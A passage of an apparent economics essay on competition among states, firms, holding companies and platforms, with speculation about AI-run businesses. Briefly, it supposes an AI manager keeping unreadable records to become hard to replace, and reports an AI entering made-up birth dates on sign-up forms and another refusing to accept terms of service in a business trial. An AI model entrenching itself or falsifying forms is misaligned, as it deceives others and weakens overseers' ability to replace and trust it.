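This is sideways relocation, but the new instrument gives companies a new reason to lobby. A low tax rate applies to every company automatically, whereas companies usually apply to an economic development office for support under the new Swiss schemes (Matteotti, Ulrich and colleagues, *International Tax 2026*, 2026). However, a research grant may produce something useful, while a low rate may attract only profits booked there on paper.

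AI-run companies would gain less than others from rules based on staff and buildings. One that has few employees and rents its computers would have almost no exempt profit and little room under the cap on credits, while the owner of the data center would have plenty of both. The rules would not apply to a small independent AI-run firm, but a thousand small firms with one owner could together exceed the €750 million threshold.

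### The American exemption

The January 2026 package also exempted companies with American parents from the two taxes that other countries use as a backstop. These companies must still pay a top-up tax in any low-tax country that collects one itself. Dom (2026) writes in *How the global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe’s tax incentives* that the deal is widely seen as a political rescue of the minimum tax, which the US government had openly opposed.

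The exemption weakens the pressure on tax havens. The Cayman Islands have no corporate tax or top-up tax, and other countries can no longer apply the backstop taxes to an American group's profits there. The United States taxes its companies' foreign profits, but mainly by averaging across countries, so heavily taxed profits in one country can offset lightly taxed profits in another. Koch and colleagues warn that the minimum tax could widen the differences it was meant to reduce, because European companies face the full rules and American companies face only some of them.

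Other countries can apply for the same treatment. They need a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and no material risk that their companies will pay less than 15%, among other conditions. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, doubts that the United States itself meets the 15% condition. The participating countries have promised to review the arrangement by 2029.

### State aid in Europe

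The European Union has long restricted its members' subsidies. Its treaties ban aid that favors particular companies and affects trade between members, unless the European Commission allows it. The Commission can also order a government to recover aid. In 2016 it told Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland fought the order in court for eight years, evidently because it placed a high value on its reputation among foreign companies.

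According to European Commission figures, state aid fell from about 2% of the EU's output in the 1980s to roughly half a percent in the mid-2000s. Governments were also privatizing companies and closing coal mines then, so the EU's rules limiting that aid explain only part of the fall. The rules don't stop a country from cutting its tax rate for all companies, and many members did so over the same period.

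Aid rose again when the Commission relaxed the rules during crises. Germany accounted for 53% of the about €672 billion in emergency aid that the Commission approved after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Governments paid out much less than that total, so it is a better measure of what they were prepared to offer than of what companies received.

In 2023, after the United States introduced large subsidies for clean technology, the Commission began to let members match offers from outside the EU. Germany used this rule to offer the battery maker Northvolt €902 million for a factory that might otherwise have gone to America. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. The case looks like upward relocation, but competition between the EU and the United States also weakened the limits on competition inside the EU.

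### The truce in Kansas City

The border between Kansas and Missouri runs through the Kansas City area, and for years both states paid companies to move a few miles across it. The cinema chain AMC went to Kansas, and the restaurant company Applebee's went to Missouri. A local foundation estimated that during the 2010s the states gave up more than $300 million in tax revenue to move about 10,000 jobs back and forth, with only a small net gain for Kansas.

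In 2019 Missouri passed a law against using state incentives to move existing jobs from the Kansas side of the Kansas City area, and the governor of Kansas issued a matching order. Companies could still get state incentives for new jobs, and cities could still offer their own tax breaks. The truce reduced a kind of waste that is easy to measure, since moving an office across the street creates no jobs for the region.

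The rivalry returned over sports teams. In 2024 Kansas offered to finance most of the cost of new stadiums for two Missouri teams, the Chiefs (football) and the Royals (baseball). Missouri offered in 2025 to pay up to half. That December the Chiefs chose Kansas, which had agreed to cover about 60% of a $3 billion stadium with bonds that future sales taxes will repay.

The public share of that one stadium, about $1.8 billion, is several times the estimated cost of the earlier fight over offices. This doesn't mean the truce failed, since the states might have fought over the Chiefs anyway and, without the truce, might have been paying for office moves as well. But a total that left out stadiums would greatly understate competition between the two states.

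### China's campaign against involution

Chinese local governments compete for factories with cheap land, tax rebates and subsidies, partly because officials have long advanced their careers by producing growth. When many cities back the same industry, it can end up with far more factories than customers need. Chinese officials call this kind of exhausting competition "involution".

Rules in force since August 2024 forbid local governments from offering selective tax breaks or subsidies without legal authority. Cities could still use a government investment fund to buy shares in a company on condition that it moved there. In January 2025 the central government told them not to set up funds to attract companies. The earlier evidence on cartels and airlines supports this approach of also restricting the next-best substitute.

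It is hard to tell how much competition has fallen. Cities don't publish all their deals, so the usual measures are factory prices, profits and unused capacity. Chinese factory prices were lower than a year earlier throughout 2025, but weak demand could explain that even without rivalry between cities. The campaign could also have moved competition abroad. China's trade surplus exceeded $1 trillion for the first time in 2025, but this is weak evidence because the surplus was already growing before the campaign.

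The campaign also leaves much of the original motive in place. A mayor who expects a promotion for building up the electric car or AI industry will probably look for another way to attract companies. Changing the criteria for promotion could matter more than banning additional policy tools, but outsiders find such changes even harder to observe.

### Tax breaks for data centers

American states face no comparable federal limit on what they offer companies, and they now compete for the data centers that AI needs. By 2025, about 36 states had exempted data centers from sales tax on equipment such as servers. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, gave up $928 million through its exemption in fiscal year 2023.

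In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's data center tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. This is a good argument for the exemption for Virginia, but a much weaker one for the country as a whole. If most of those data centers would otherwise have gone to Ohio or Texas, the states together gave up tax revenue mainly to determine where they were built.

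Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model probably overstates the waste here, since it assumes a fixed total amount of capital. Tax breaks may attract some data centers that companies would otherwise have built abroad or not at all. Tax breaks also matter less if the main shortage is electricity, because companies will then build wherever they can get power.

It is difficult for a state to stop offering exemptions on its own. In 2024 Georgia's legislature voted to suspend its exemption for new projects, and the governor vetoed the bill. A truce among all the states would remove the fear of losing investment to a neighbor, but many more states would have to sign it than signed the one in Kansas City.

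### Fighting over the national rule

Restricting competition between states requires a national rule, and states may then fight over what it should be. Gordon and Landa, in *National Conflict in a Federal System*, argue that federations can have more of this conflict than countries with a single central government. In their model, the conflict arises because a state can add stricter rules of its own if a national minimum is too low for it, but can't go below a minimum that is too high. The model doesn't assume that the national government becomes more valuable to control.

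Suppose two states share a river. Looking only at its own costs and benefits, the strict state would choose a pollution standard of 6 and the lenient one a standard of 2. Each also benefits from the other's rules, but only half as much as from its own. If both must follow a single national standard and cannot add to it, the strict state wants 9 and the lenient one wants 3. If the national standard is only a minimum, the strict state still wants 9, but the lenient one wants 2, because it knows its neighbor will choose at least 6 anyway and it can enjoy the cleaner river without tightening its own rules. The gap between the national standards they want grows from 6 to 7.

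Each state can also spend resources on pushing the national standard up or down. With the cost of pushing it by c units set at c²/2, Gordon and Landa's equations give these totals for the two states together:

| National standard at the start | Conflict with a national minimum | Conflict with a single standard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 5.5 | 9.8 | 9.0 |

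The federation has less conflict when the national standard starts low, because the strict state can exceed it on its own, and more when the standard starts high, because the lenient state can't opt out. With many states, the gap between their preferred standards can also be smaller in a federation. Gordon and Landa suggest that their model fits strong conservative resistance to large federal programs in the United States, but they don't test it against data.

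Wärneryd's finding that federal hierarchies can waste less is compatible with this, because people in that model fight over shares of income, not over a rule that applies to everyone. Even in Gordon and Landa's model, each state prefers a national standard that states may exceed to the same standard with no additions allowed, so a federation can have more conflict and still suit its members better.

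The American fight over state AI laws is about this choice. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state rules on AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so supporters of an override still needed Congress to pass one, and the fight continued in 2026.

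Supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would burden AI companies, especially small ones. Opponents answer that Congress has passed little regulation of its own, so an override would mostly remove rules without replacing them. In the river example, this corresponds to a low national standard with no state additions, the most expensive case in the table. The strict state then pushes harder, because changing the national standard is its only way to get stricter rules. If the model is a fair guide, an override combined with weak federal rules would move the conflict to Washington and increase it.

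Political spending shows how much the outcome matters to AI companies. A group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and favors a single national framework. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Nobody knows what the same donors would have spent if the states had kept the final say, so these sums don't show that the prospect of a national rule increased their spending.

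A federal override might also leave states free to compete in other ways. In his order, Trump asked for a proposed federal law that would leave most state rules on data center infrastructure in place. Under such a law, states could no longer attract AI companies with lighter regulation than their neighbors, but they could still offer tax breaks.

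## Holding companies and common owners

Companies can end a rivalry by coming under the same owner, which states can rarely do. A parent company can forbid its firms to undercut each other, whereas independent rivals could not legally agree to such a rule. But the firms still have to share the parent's money, and they may compete for that instead.

### What a parent can coordinate

Suppose one of the twelve delivery firms earns $4 an order on 50 orders a day. A $1 discount would cost it $50 on those orders but bring in 30 new ones earning $3 each, so the firm would gain $40. If 20 of the new orders came from sister firms, however, the sisters would lose $80. The parent would be $40 worse off overall, so it would cancel the discount.

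Now suppose the new customers come evenly from all eleven other firms, only three of which are sisters. The sisters together lose about 8 orders, worth $33, so the parent still gains $7. In this example, the parent loses money on the discount only if the sisters lose more than 10 of the 30 orders. A parent therefore reduces price competition most when it owns close substitutes, such as firms serving the same streets. If it owned one firm in each of four cities, it would have no reason to stop any of them from cutting prices.

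### Competing for the parent's money

Headquarters can take money from one division and give it to another, whereas a bank can refuse a loan but usually can't move money between its borrowers. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, calls this reallocation winner-picking and argues that it can create value even if headquarters cannot raise more money from outside.

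For example, suppose a parent has $10 million to invest in two firms. A firm that receives I million dollars earns 2q√I million, where q is 2 at the strong firm and 1 at the weak one. If each firm gets $5 million, they earn $13.4 million together. They earn the most, $14.1 million, if the parent gives the strong firm $8 million and the weak one $2 million. Stein's model implies that headquarters may allocate money better when it oversees a small, focused set of projects.

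This argument holds even if the chief executive wants a big empire, because she would presumably still want an empire of any given size to be as valuable as possible. Yet many observers of large companies have reported the opposite, with strong divisions subsidizing weak ones. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Scharfstein and Stein attribute this to two conflicts of interest, one between division managers and the chief executive and the other between the chief executive and shareholders.

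In the model, division managers can spend time on their work or on improving their bargaining position, for instance by speaking at conferences to attract job offers. The manager of a weak division loses less by neglecting the work, because an hour of it produces little. To keep that manager, the chief executive has to offer more cash or a bigger budget.

In the two-firm example, suppose each manager enjoys perks and status worth 10% of what their firm earns, and could get an outside offer worth $500,000. The strong firm's manager already enjoys $1.13 million, so has no reason to leave. The weak firm's manager enjoys $283,000 and needs another $217,000 to stay. The chief executive could pay this in cash, or she could raise the weak firm's budget from $2 million to $6.25 million, which would lift its earnings to $5 million and its manager's perks and status to $500,000.

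The bigger budget costs the group $1.4 million in lost earnings. If the chief executive's own perks are worth 5% of the group's earnings, her share of that loss is only $70,000. Paying cash would cost her $217,000 if she could otherwise spend the money as she liked. So she chooses the bigger budget, though the shareholders would much prefer her to pay cash. Scharfstein and Stein expect the largest distortions when divisions differ a lot in strength and the chief executive has little personal stake in the results.

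AI managers don't get job offers, so this kind of bargaining may largely disappear from AI-run groups. In another version of the model, managers keep confusing accounts so that nobody else can easily take over. That version would apply better here, because an AI system could make itself hard to replace by keeping unreadable records. The conflict at the top could also remain, since an AI-run parent that is rewarded for growth may misallocate money even if its subsidiaries never ask for any.

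### Does the money go to the right place?

Early tests mostly supported the pessimists. In 1997 Owen Lamont studied oil companies after the oil price collapsed in 1986. The companies also cut investment in their non-oil businesses, which shows that divisions share a budget but not whether the companies had been using it well. A year later, Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz found that a division's investment depended partly on the cash its sister divisions earned. This dependence was no stronger for divisions with the best prospects, although winner-picking implies that it should be. In 2000 Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales found that companies sent more money to weak divisions when their divisions had very different prospects.

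All these studies had trouble measuring a division's prospects. Researchers usually estimated them from the stock prices of specialized companies in the same industry, but a conglomerate's division may differ from those companies in ways that stock prices don't reflect. Diversified companies also traded at lower prices than comparable sets of specialized ones, but later work attributed part of that gap to the kind of company that diversifies.

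*Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms* (2015), by Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller, provides a cleaner test using new airline routes. When a route shortened the trip from a company's headquarters to one of its factories, managers could supervise that factory more easily, so investing there became more attractive. Companies that were short of funds invested and hired more at that factory and cut back by about the same amount at their others. They cut more at factories that were less productive, far from headquarters or outside the main business, and company-wide productivity rose.

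This is good evidence that headquarters can pick winners. It doesn't rule out lobbying, since factory managers may find it easier to make their case when senior managers can visit easily, but lobbying alone would not explain the rise in productivity. The study is also limited to factories, whose managers probably have less bargaining power than the head of a large division.

Shared money also affects competition with outsiders. In a 2013 study of French business groups, Xavier Boutin and colleagues found that fewer firms entered a market when the groups already in it had more cash. The effect was stronger where outside funding was hard to get and where the groups moved more money among their own firms. A parent can thus use its money to discourage new rivals as well as to fight existing ones. AI-run start-ups may be cheap enough to try anyway, but one that needs months of advertising before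 it breaks even would have the same reason to stay away.

### Sears Holdings

Edward Lampert, a hedge fund manager, combined Sears with the discount chain Kmart in 2005 and later made competition between divisions official policy at Sears, where buyers and stores had fought over supplier money decades earlier. In 2008 he split the company into about thirty units, each with its own president and profit figures. The units covered products such as clothing and appliances, brands such as Kenmore, and services such as computing and human resources. Lampert argued that separate accounts would produce better information and make managers responsible for their results.

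Mina Kimes described the results in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in 2013, drawing largely on interviews with former executives. Units negotiated contracts with each other for services and competed for Lampert's money. The appliance unit had to pay Kenmore a fee, so it could earn more by promoting other manufacturers' appliances. Units also paid for space in the company's advertising circulars, and the sporting goods unit once bought a prominent spot in a Mother's Day circular to advertise a minibike for boys. Managers' bonuses depended heavily on their own unit's results.

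In the delivery example, the parent cancels a discount if the sister firms would lose more than the discounting firm would gain. Sears did roughly the opposite, because its managers earned more by ignoring the harm their decisions did to other units. The company could have charged a unit for that harm, but each charge would have required another negotiation.

Sears's annual revenue fell from $53 billion in 2006 to less than $17 billion in 2017, and the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2018. The reorganization can't explain all of this, because revenue had started falling before 2008, Walmart and Amazon were taking customers, and Lampert spent little on the stores while the company bought back billions of dollars of its own shares. Former executives may also have wanted to blame him. The minibike and the Kenmore fees are better evidence than the bankruptcy because they show the harm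 directly.

An owner could repeat the experiment with AI-run units in an afternoon. Thirty agents with separate accounts and instructions to maximize their own profits would have much the same incentives as Lampert's managers, and they could negotiate with each other without breaks.

### When another manager does harm

A parent company usually adds managers as well as money. Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, examine what happens when managers enjoy making decisions. They cite an experiment in which people, on average, valued making the decision themselves at 17% of the money at stake.

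In the simplest version of the model, two firms each know their own market but ignore the harm they do to each other. A manager above them cares about both but only sometimes knows the right decision. When she doesn't, she can guess or let the firm decide. If she didn't enjoy deciding, she would delegate whenever that was better for the group, and adding her would always help.

Suppose she knows the right decision half the time, a guess costs the group 10 on average, and she values making the decision herself at 7. The table shows how the result depends on the harm a firm does to its sister firm when it decides alone.

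| Harm to the sister firm | What an uninformed manager does | Average cost without her | Average cost with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lets the firm decide | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Guesses | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | Guesses | 6 | 5 |

When the harm is 4, delegating would save the group 6, but the manager keeps control because deciding is worth 7 to her. The group would be better off without her. When the harm is 2, delegating would save 8, so she delegates. When the harm is 6, even a manager who guesses half the time is better than none. Adding a layer is therefore riskiest when the firms affect each other moderately.

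Dessein and Holden also find that managers at the top tend to delegate least. In their example, a university president could leave a hiring decision to the dean of the business school. The dean might not know whom to hire either, and would then pass the decision to the head of the economics division, who cares mainly about that division. The president is less willing to delegate than the dean, who can count on the division head to know the candidates. As the taste for power grows, the top layer is therefore often the first worth removing. The model is consistent with evidence that firms in poorer countries tend to be smaller and more centralized, but there are many other possible reasons for that pattern.

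An AI system at the parent might have no taste for making decisions itself, and it could read its firms' order books directly. If it knew the right decision 90% of the time, it would reduce the cost in all three rows of the table, even if it guessed the rest of the time. However, an owner could recreate the problem by requiring it to approve every decision. People might do this for safety, and the added safety could justify it, but in the model this requirement has the same effect as a strong taste for power.

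### Cartel bans and mergers

A law that stops rivals from coordinating by contract but lets them merge gives them a reason to merge. The United States had such a law for a while. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned agreements in restraint of trade, but in 1895 the Supreme Court refused to break up a merger that gave one company nearly all American sugar refining. In 1897 the Court applied the Act to a railroad cartel, even though the railroads said their rates were reasonable.

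Six makers of iron pipe divided up cities and rigged bids until an appeals court ruled against them in 1898. A little over a year later, all six belonged to one company.

In *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* (1985), George Bittlingmayer argued that such rulings were a major cause of the wave of mergers in American industry around 1900. Naomi Lamoreaux counted more than 1,800 firms that disappeared into larger ones between 1895 and 1904. Of the 93 new companies whose market shares she could trace, 42 controlled at least 70% of their industry.

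Lamoreaux put more weight on economic conditions. Many industries had recently built expensive factories, and when demand collapsed in the depression of the 1890s, firms cut prices to keep those factories running. They had often tried agreements first, but the agreements failed. On this view, owners would have wanted mergers even without the Sherman Act, because a merger is harder to cheat on than an agreement.

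Evidence from other countries is mixed. Britain also had many mergers around 1900, though it didn't prosecute cartels. German courts enforced cartel contracts, and Germany had no merger wave on the American scale. The law probably affected how firms coordinated more than whether they wanted to.

Some mergers ended competition only temporarily. High prices attracted new firms, which took customers from many of the merged companies. United States Steel made about two thirds of the country's steel when it was founded in 1901 and around half by 1920.

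Britain offers a better test, because its law against price agreements affected some industries and not others. In the mid-1950s such agreements were common in British manufacturing. A 1956 law made firms register them, and after a special court struck down some of them in early cases in 1959, firms abandoned most of the rest. Britain had no general merger control until 1965. In *The Effects of Competition* (2002), George Symeonidis compared industries that had been fixing prices with industries that had not. Concentration rose substantially in the price-fixing industries relative to the others. He found no clear lasting effect on profit margins, apparently because the remaining firms were fewer and larger.

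Some of this concentration came from firms that merged when they could no longer collude, but some came from competition. When prices fall, a market may support fewer firms, and the least efficient close or sell out. Their exit is a loss only if the survivors raise prices above the level that covers their costs. Symeonidis's later work suggests that productivity grew faster after the cartels ended, so the acquirers were probably not the only ones to benefit.

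A government that banned AI-run rivals from sharing prices but put no limit on common ownership could expect a similar response. It might come sooner than it did in 1898. Combining the staff and offices of merged human companies takes years, but the buyer of an AI-run firm could change the firm's instructions the same day.

### Shareholders in common

An owner can benefit from less competition between companies without fully controlling them. Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard hold shares in most big American airlines. A fare war between two of these airlines moves money from one part of a fund's portfolio to another, and some of it goes to passengers through lower fares.

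José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) tested whether this affects fares in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*. They assumed that an airline gives some weight to its rivals' profits because its shareholders own the rivals too. If votes match shareholdings, that weight is:

sum over investors of (stake in the airline × stake in the rival) / sum over investors of (stake in the airline)²

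Suppose one fund owns 20% of both airlines and thousands of small investors own the rest. The weight is then close to 1, so each airline should act as though the two had merged. If another investor buys 20% of the first airline and nothing in the second, the weight for the first airline falls to 0.5. In practice, a fund with 20% of the votes might have less influence than this in either case.

Azar and colleagues combined these weights with the airlines' market shares on each route to measure concentration. They found that fares rose where common ownership increased, and estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher on the average route than they would have been with separate owners. The pattern also appeared when they used only the changes in common ownership caused by BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager, which BlackRock presumably didn't make to influence airfares.

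Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. They found that the correlation with fares came from the market shares in the measure, not from who owned the airlines. For two airlines with equal market shares and a weight of 0.5, common ownership adds 0.25 to measured concentration. If one airline grows to 80% of the route, the addition falls to 0.16 even though ownership has not changed. Market shares and fares can change together for many reasons, such as new demand on a route, so a correlation between them is weak evidence about the effect of shareholders. The results also depended on assumptions about who controlled airlines during their bankruptcies.

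Azar and colleagues have defended their findings, and the dispute has spread to other industries. Miguel Antón and colleagues found that executives' pay depends less on their own company's results where rivals share more owners, which would weaken competition without anyone ordering it. But Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson found that breakfast cereal pricing was more consistent with companies considering only their own profits than with companies also considering their shareholders' other holdings. The airline evidence by itself seems too fragile to show that passive shareholders raise prices.

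That applies less to AI-run firms than it might seem to. The weak step in the argument is how a fund's interest reaches the person who sets fares. The owner of several AI-run firms could easily write the weight into their instructions, whether 0.5 or 1.

### One owner, many nominal rivals

Competition law mostly treats a parent and the firms it fully controls as one actor. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Copperweld* (1984) that a company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, because they have a single interest. The European Court of Justice adopted a similar rule in *Viho* (1996). Because EU law also holds the group responsible as one actor, the European Commission can usually fine a parent for a cartel that its wholly owned subsidiary joined.

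Delivery Hero and Glovo formed a cartel by agreeing not to hire each other's staff while Delivery Hero owned only part of Glovo. The same agreement would have been an ordinary staffing policy once Delivery Hero took full control.

The rule doesn't protect everything a group does. Authorities can block the purchase of a rival, and a dominant group can still break the law by excluding competitors. But merger control applies to acquisitions, and an owner of AI-run firms may not need to acquire any. It could found twelve delivery firms with different names, apps and colors, and set their prices together from the start. Founding them would not trigger a merger review, and their joint pricing would not be a conspiracy.

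Customers comparing companies with the same owner might think they were comparing rivals, and so might a city that received three such companies' bids for a contract. European procurement law lets a public buyer reject related companies' bids that were not prepared independently, but diners comparing apps have no such protection.

The boundary is less clear when a parent owns only part of a subsidiary. American courts disagree about how much it must own for the two to count as one actor, and sharing a brand or a joint venture isn't enough by itself. In *American Needle* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to treat the National Football League's 32 teams as one actor when they licensed their logos together, because each team had its own economic interests.

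### One model, many owners

The twelve delivery firms might instead have twelve owners who all rent the same AI model. Under *American Needle*, the firms would almost certainly count as separate, since one firm's earnings do not go to the others. If copies of the model exchanged messages and agreed on a price, the firms' owners would have good reason to worry about a cartel case.

It is much less clear what happens if the copies never communicate. Each might conclude that the others will reason as it does, and so charge a high price. American law generally requires an agreement, and firms that merely behave alike haven't made one. (Whether AI agents do reach high prices without communicating is a separate question, which simulated markets can help answer.)

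Recent cases about pricing software give some guidance. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because using the same supplier did not by itself restrain trade. The hotel guests who sued had dropped their claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The US Justice Department objected to such pooling when it sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. The settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage from using rivals' current private data to set rents, and let it train its models only on data at least a year old.

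The operator of Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system, told travel agencies that it was limiting online discounts to 3%. The EU's top court ruled in 2016 that agencies that knew of the message and didn't distance themselves from it could be presumed to have taken part in a cartel. By analogy, an AI developer that announced a pricing policy for its model might expose its customers to the same presumption, but a developer whose training happened to favor high prices would be harder to accuse.

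California has gone a little further and, since January 2026, has specifically banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The ban covers tools that use competitors' data, but it's uncertain how it would apply to a general AI model that had read competitors' public prices on its own.

Unrelated firms running the same model might coordinate better than sister firms running different ones. The law deals mainly with who owns the firms and whether they agreed to coordinate. For AI-run firms, it may become just as useful to know which model set the price and whose data it used.

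### Pion

Some companies are already trying to operate many AI-run businesses at once. Light Anchor says it has one main consumer brand and several experimental stores, all run by AI agents on a shared system, and hopes to have thousands. Its account appears in *Light Anchor*, a profile on the website of its start-up investor, Y Combinator. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* describes a service that creates an autonomous company from a single prompt, with an agent that maximizes revenue while trying to avoid bankruptcy. An agent that took this goal literally would spend all its profit on winning more customers, so a market full of such companies could be fiercely competitive even if none of them were trying to make a profit.

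Pion, the platform that Andon Labs opened to others in September, is better documented. It gives an agent email, a phone, banking, a browser and a secure computer, according to the announcement that Slashdot quotes. It is a research preview with a waiting list. Andon Labs wants outsiders to try many more kinds of business than it could run alone.

Andon Labs began studying AI-run businesses to learn when AI systems could acquire resources on their own, including systems that might use the money for harmful ends. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the announcement, reports that the company expects large numbers of unattended businesses to cause more accidents, so it wants strong automated monitoring in place first.

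For now, Andon Labs acts much like a parent company to its own businesses. Its San Francisco shop had used up $40,000 of its initial $100,000 by September. The shop's AI manager hired two people, but Fortune reported that Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay. We can learn little from a shop with that backing about how AI-run firms would behave if their survival were at stake. In Sweden, an Andon Labs café run by an AI system passed an inspection by the labor authorities. The fifteen businesses in the MMM-Bench trial could also ask people for help. Faisal counted 21 such requests from GPT-6.2 Astra, which wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini 4 Neon asked less often, but twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms.

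Andon Labs can tell its own businesses not to bid against each other for the same Google ads. Under competition law, that would probably count as a company managing its own advertising. But once the platform is open, Andon Labs could be organizing a cartel if it gave the same order to fifteen businesses with fifteen different owners.

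## Platforms as rule-makers for the businesses on them

A platform such as Pion can give orders to businesses it doesn't own, much as a government agency can. In *Platform Rules*, Boudreau and Hagiu (2009) therefore describe platforms as private regulators. In their cases, which ranged from Facebook to Roppongi Hills, a Tokyo property development, platform owners relied heavily on rules about who could take part and how, as well as on prices.

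The economist Jean Tirole divides a platform's rule-making into four roles, which *Platform Governance and Regulation* (Parker, 2015) lists as competition authority, price regulator, licensing authority and enforcer. Suppose the twelve delivery firms in the example city start taking orders through one comparison app. The app's owner decides which firms may join, what fee they pay, which firm a diner sees first and when to suspend a firm for late deliveries. The owner can change these rules overnight, while a city council might need a year to change similar ones. The owner also earns more from some rules than from others.

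### Cheaper comparison

A diner who has opened one firm's app might need 50 cents' worth of effort to check another firm's price. Each firm can then charge up to 50 cents more than its cheapest rival before the diner gains by looking further. If the comparison app cuts that effort to 5 cents, each firm can charge only up to 5 cents more. eBay made a similar change in 2011, when it began grouping identical products on one page with the cheapest first. Michael Dinerstein and colleagues found that sellers responded by lowering their prices (*Consumer Price Search and Platform Design in Internet Commerce*, 2018).

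Lower margins also shrink the prize the firms compete for. Suppose the app cuts the profit available in the city from $100 million to $40 million and raises decisiveness from 0.79 to 1, because a slightly better offer now wins more orders. By the Tullock formula, the firms' total spending falls from $72 million to about $37 million. But the profit they keep falls from $28 million to $3 million, so one bad month is far more likely to close a firm. The dissipation rate rises from 72% to 92%, even though diners are $60 million better off.

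A platform can also limit competition by banning one form of it, as Andon Labs did with cold outreach in the MMM-Bench trial. When a government restricts platforms, they may find ways around the limits. During the pandemic, several American cities capped the commissions that delivery apps could charge independent restaurants. Zhuoxin Li and Gang Wang found in *Regulating Powerful Platforms* that these restaurants then received fewer orders, while chains not covered by the caps received more. The apps had apparently started recommending restaurants that still paid full commission.

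Lower platform fees may not lead to lower prices. In a simulation of app stores, *Merger Analysis in the App Economy* finds that cutting the store's fee raises app prices, because developers who relied on advertising then find it more profitable to charge users.

### When the platform sells too

Many platforms compete against the businesses they regulate. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded a large set of products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon, and checked ten months later which of these products Amazon had begun to sell itself. Amazon had begun to sell 3% of them, and was more likely to choose products with high sales and good reviews. It was less likely to choose products that took a lot of work to sell, for example because customers asked many questions.

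Zhu and Liu then compared these products with similar ones that Amazon had not started selling. Amazon's entry increased demand and reduced shipping costs, but discouraged the affected sellers from expanding on the platform. This comparison can't rule out that Amazon had picked products whose sales were about to grow anyway.

The threat of entry alone can change what businesses do. *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) studied Android developers in markets that Google seemed likely to enter because Apple had already entered the same markets on the iPhone. The developers improved the threatened apps less, raised those apps' prices, and moved their effort to new apps and to apps in markets Google seemed unlikely to enter. Wen and Zhu note that this shift may have pushed developers into less profitable areas, but may also have kept them from building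 more copies of the same thing.

*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) has the broadest evidence. It covers 22 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple released an app, or added a feature to the iPhone's operating system, that competed with apps in its own store. Leyden compared these apps with similar ones in Google's store, where Apple had not entered. On average, Apple's entry reduced the number of new competing apps by about 22%, with no detectable change in the number of competing apps that exited.

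Existing developers also started charging for apps that had been free, although Apple's product cost nothing. Leyden's interpretation is that Apple had taken over the part of the market funded by advertising. The share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points when Apple built the feature into the operating system, but barely changed when Apple released a separate app. Demand grew for apps that differed from Apple's, but not for the closest substitutes. Many of the markets showed no effect.

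Other studies disagree even about whether a platform's entry helps or harms the apps it competes with. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, which covered 6,620 apps, found that rival photography apps became 9.6% more likely to receive major updates after Google released Google Photos in 2015. The extra attention that Google brought to photo apps seems to explain this better than rivals' efforts to keep up with Google. In *Choosing Product Space*, Yu found that Apple's entry increased the sales of independent apps and Google's reduced them. A general ban on platforms competing with the businesses on them would therefore sometimes remove useful competition.

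Amazon tended to avoid products that needed a lot of work, which protected the sellers of those products. AI could remove that protection, because it can answer customers' questions cheaply. The operator of a platform for AI-run businesses might also hold a successful business's instructions and records, and could copy the whole business in a day unless its contracts forbade it.

### Reviews and paid positions

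A ranking gives businesses something new to compete over. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, monitored private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited people to buy a product and review it favorably in exchange for a refund. They followed about 1,500 such products. Ratings and review counts rose while the sellers were recruiting, but only for a short time.

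After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, one-star reviews became more common, especially for new products. This suggests that most of the sellers were promoting poor products rather than helping good ones get noticed. He et al. also used a brief period in 2020 when Amazon changed how it policed reviews, and found that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales. Amazon's ban on bought reviews makes them riskier, but sellers still have a reason to buy them because high ratings bring in customers.

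Amazon also openly sells prominent placement. Its advertising revenue rose 80%, from $31 billion in 2021 to $56 billion in 2024, while the fees it earned from independent sellers for commissions, storage and delivery rose 51%. Some of the advertising money came from video ads and from brands that don't sell on the site themselves, so the figures are only a rough measure of rivalry between sellers.

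Suppose the top position in the comparison app brings a delivery firm 30 extra orders a day, each worth $4. A firm gains if it pays less than $120 a day for the position, and with twelve similar firms bidding, the price will approach $120. The winner is hardly better off than the losers, and the app's owner keeps nearly all the gain.

A platform's owner gains when the businesses on it compete harder, as the bribed managers do in the model of corrupt organizations, and can increase that competition by pushing unpaid results further down the screen. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, accused Amazon of crowding out relevant search results with advertisements. Amazon denies breaking the law.

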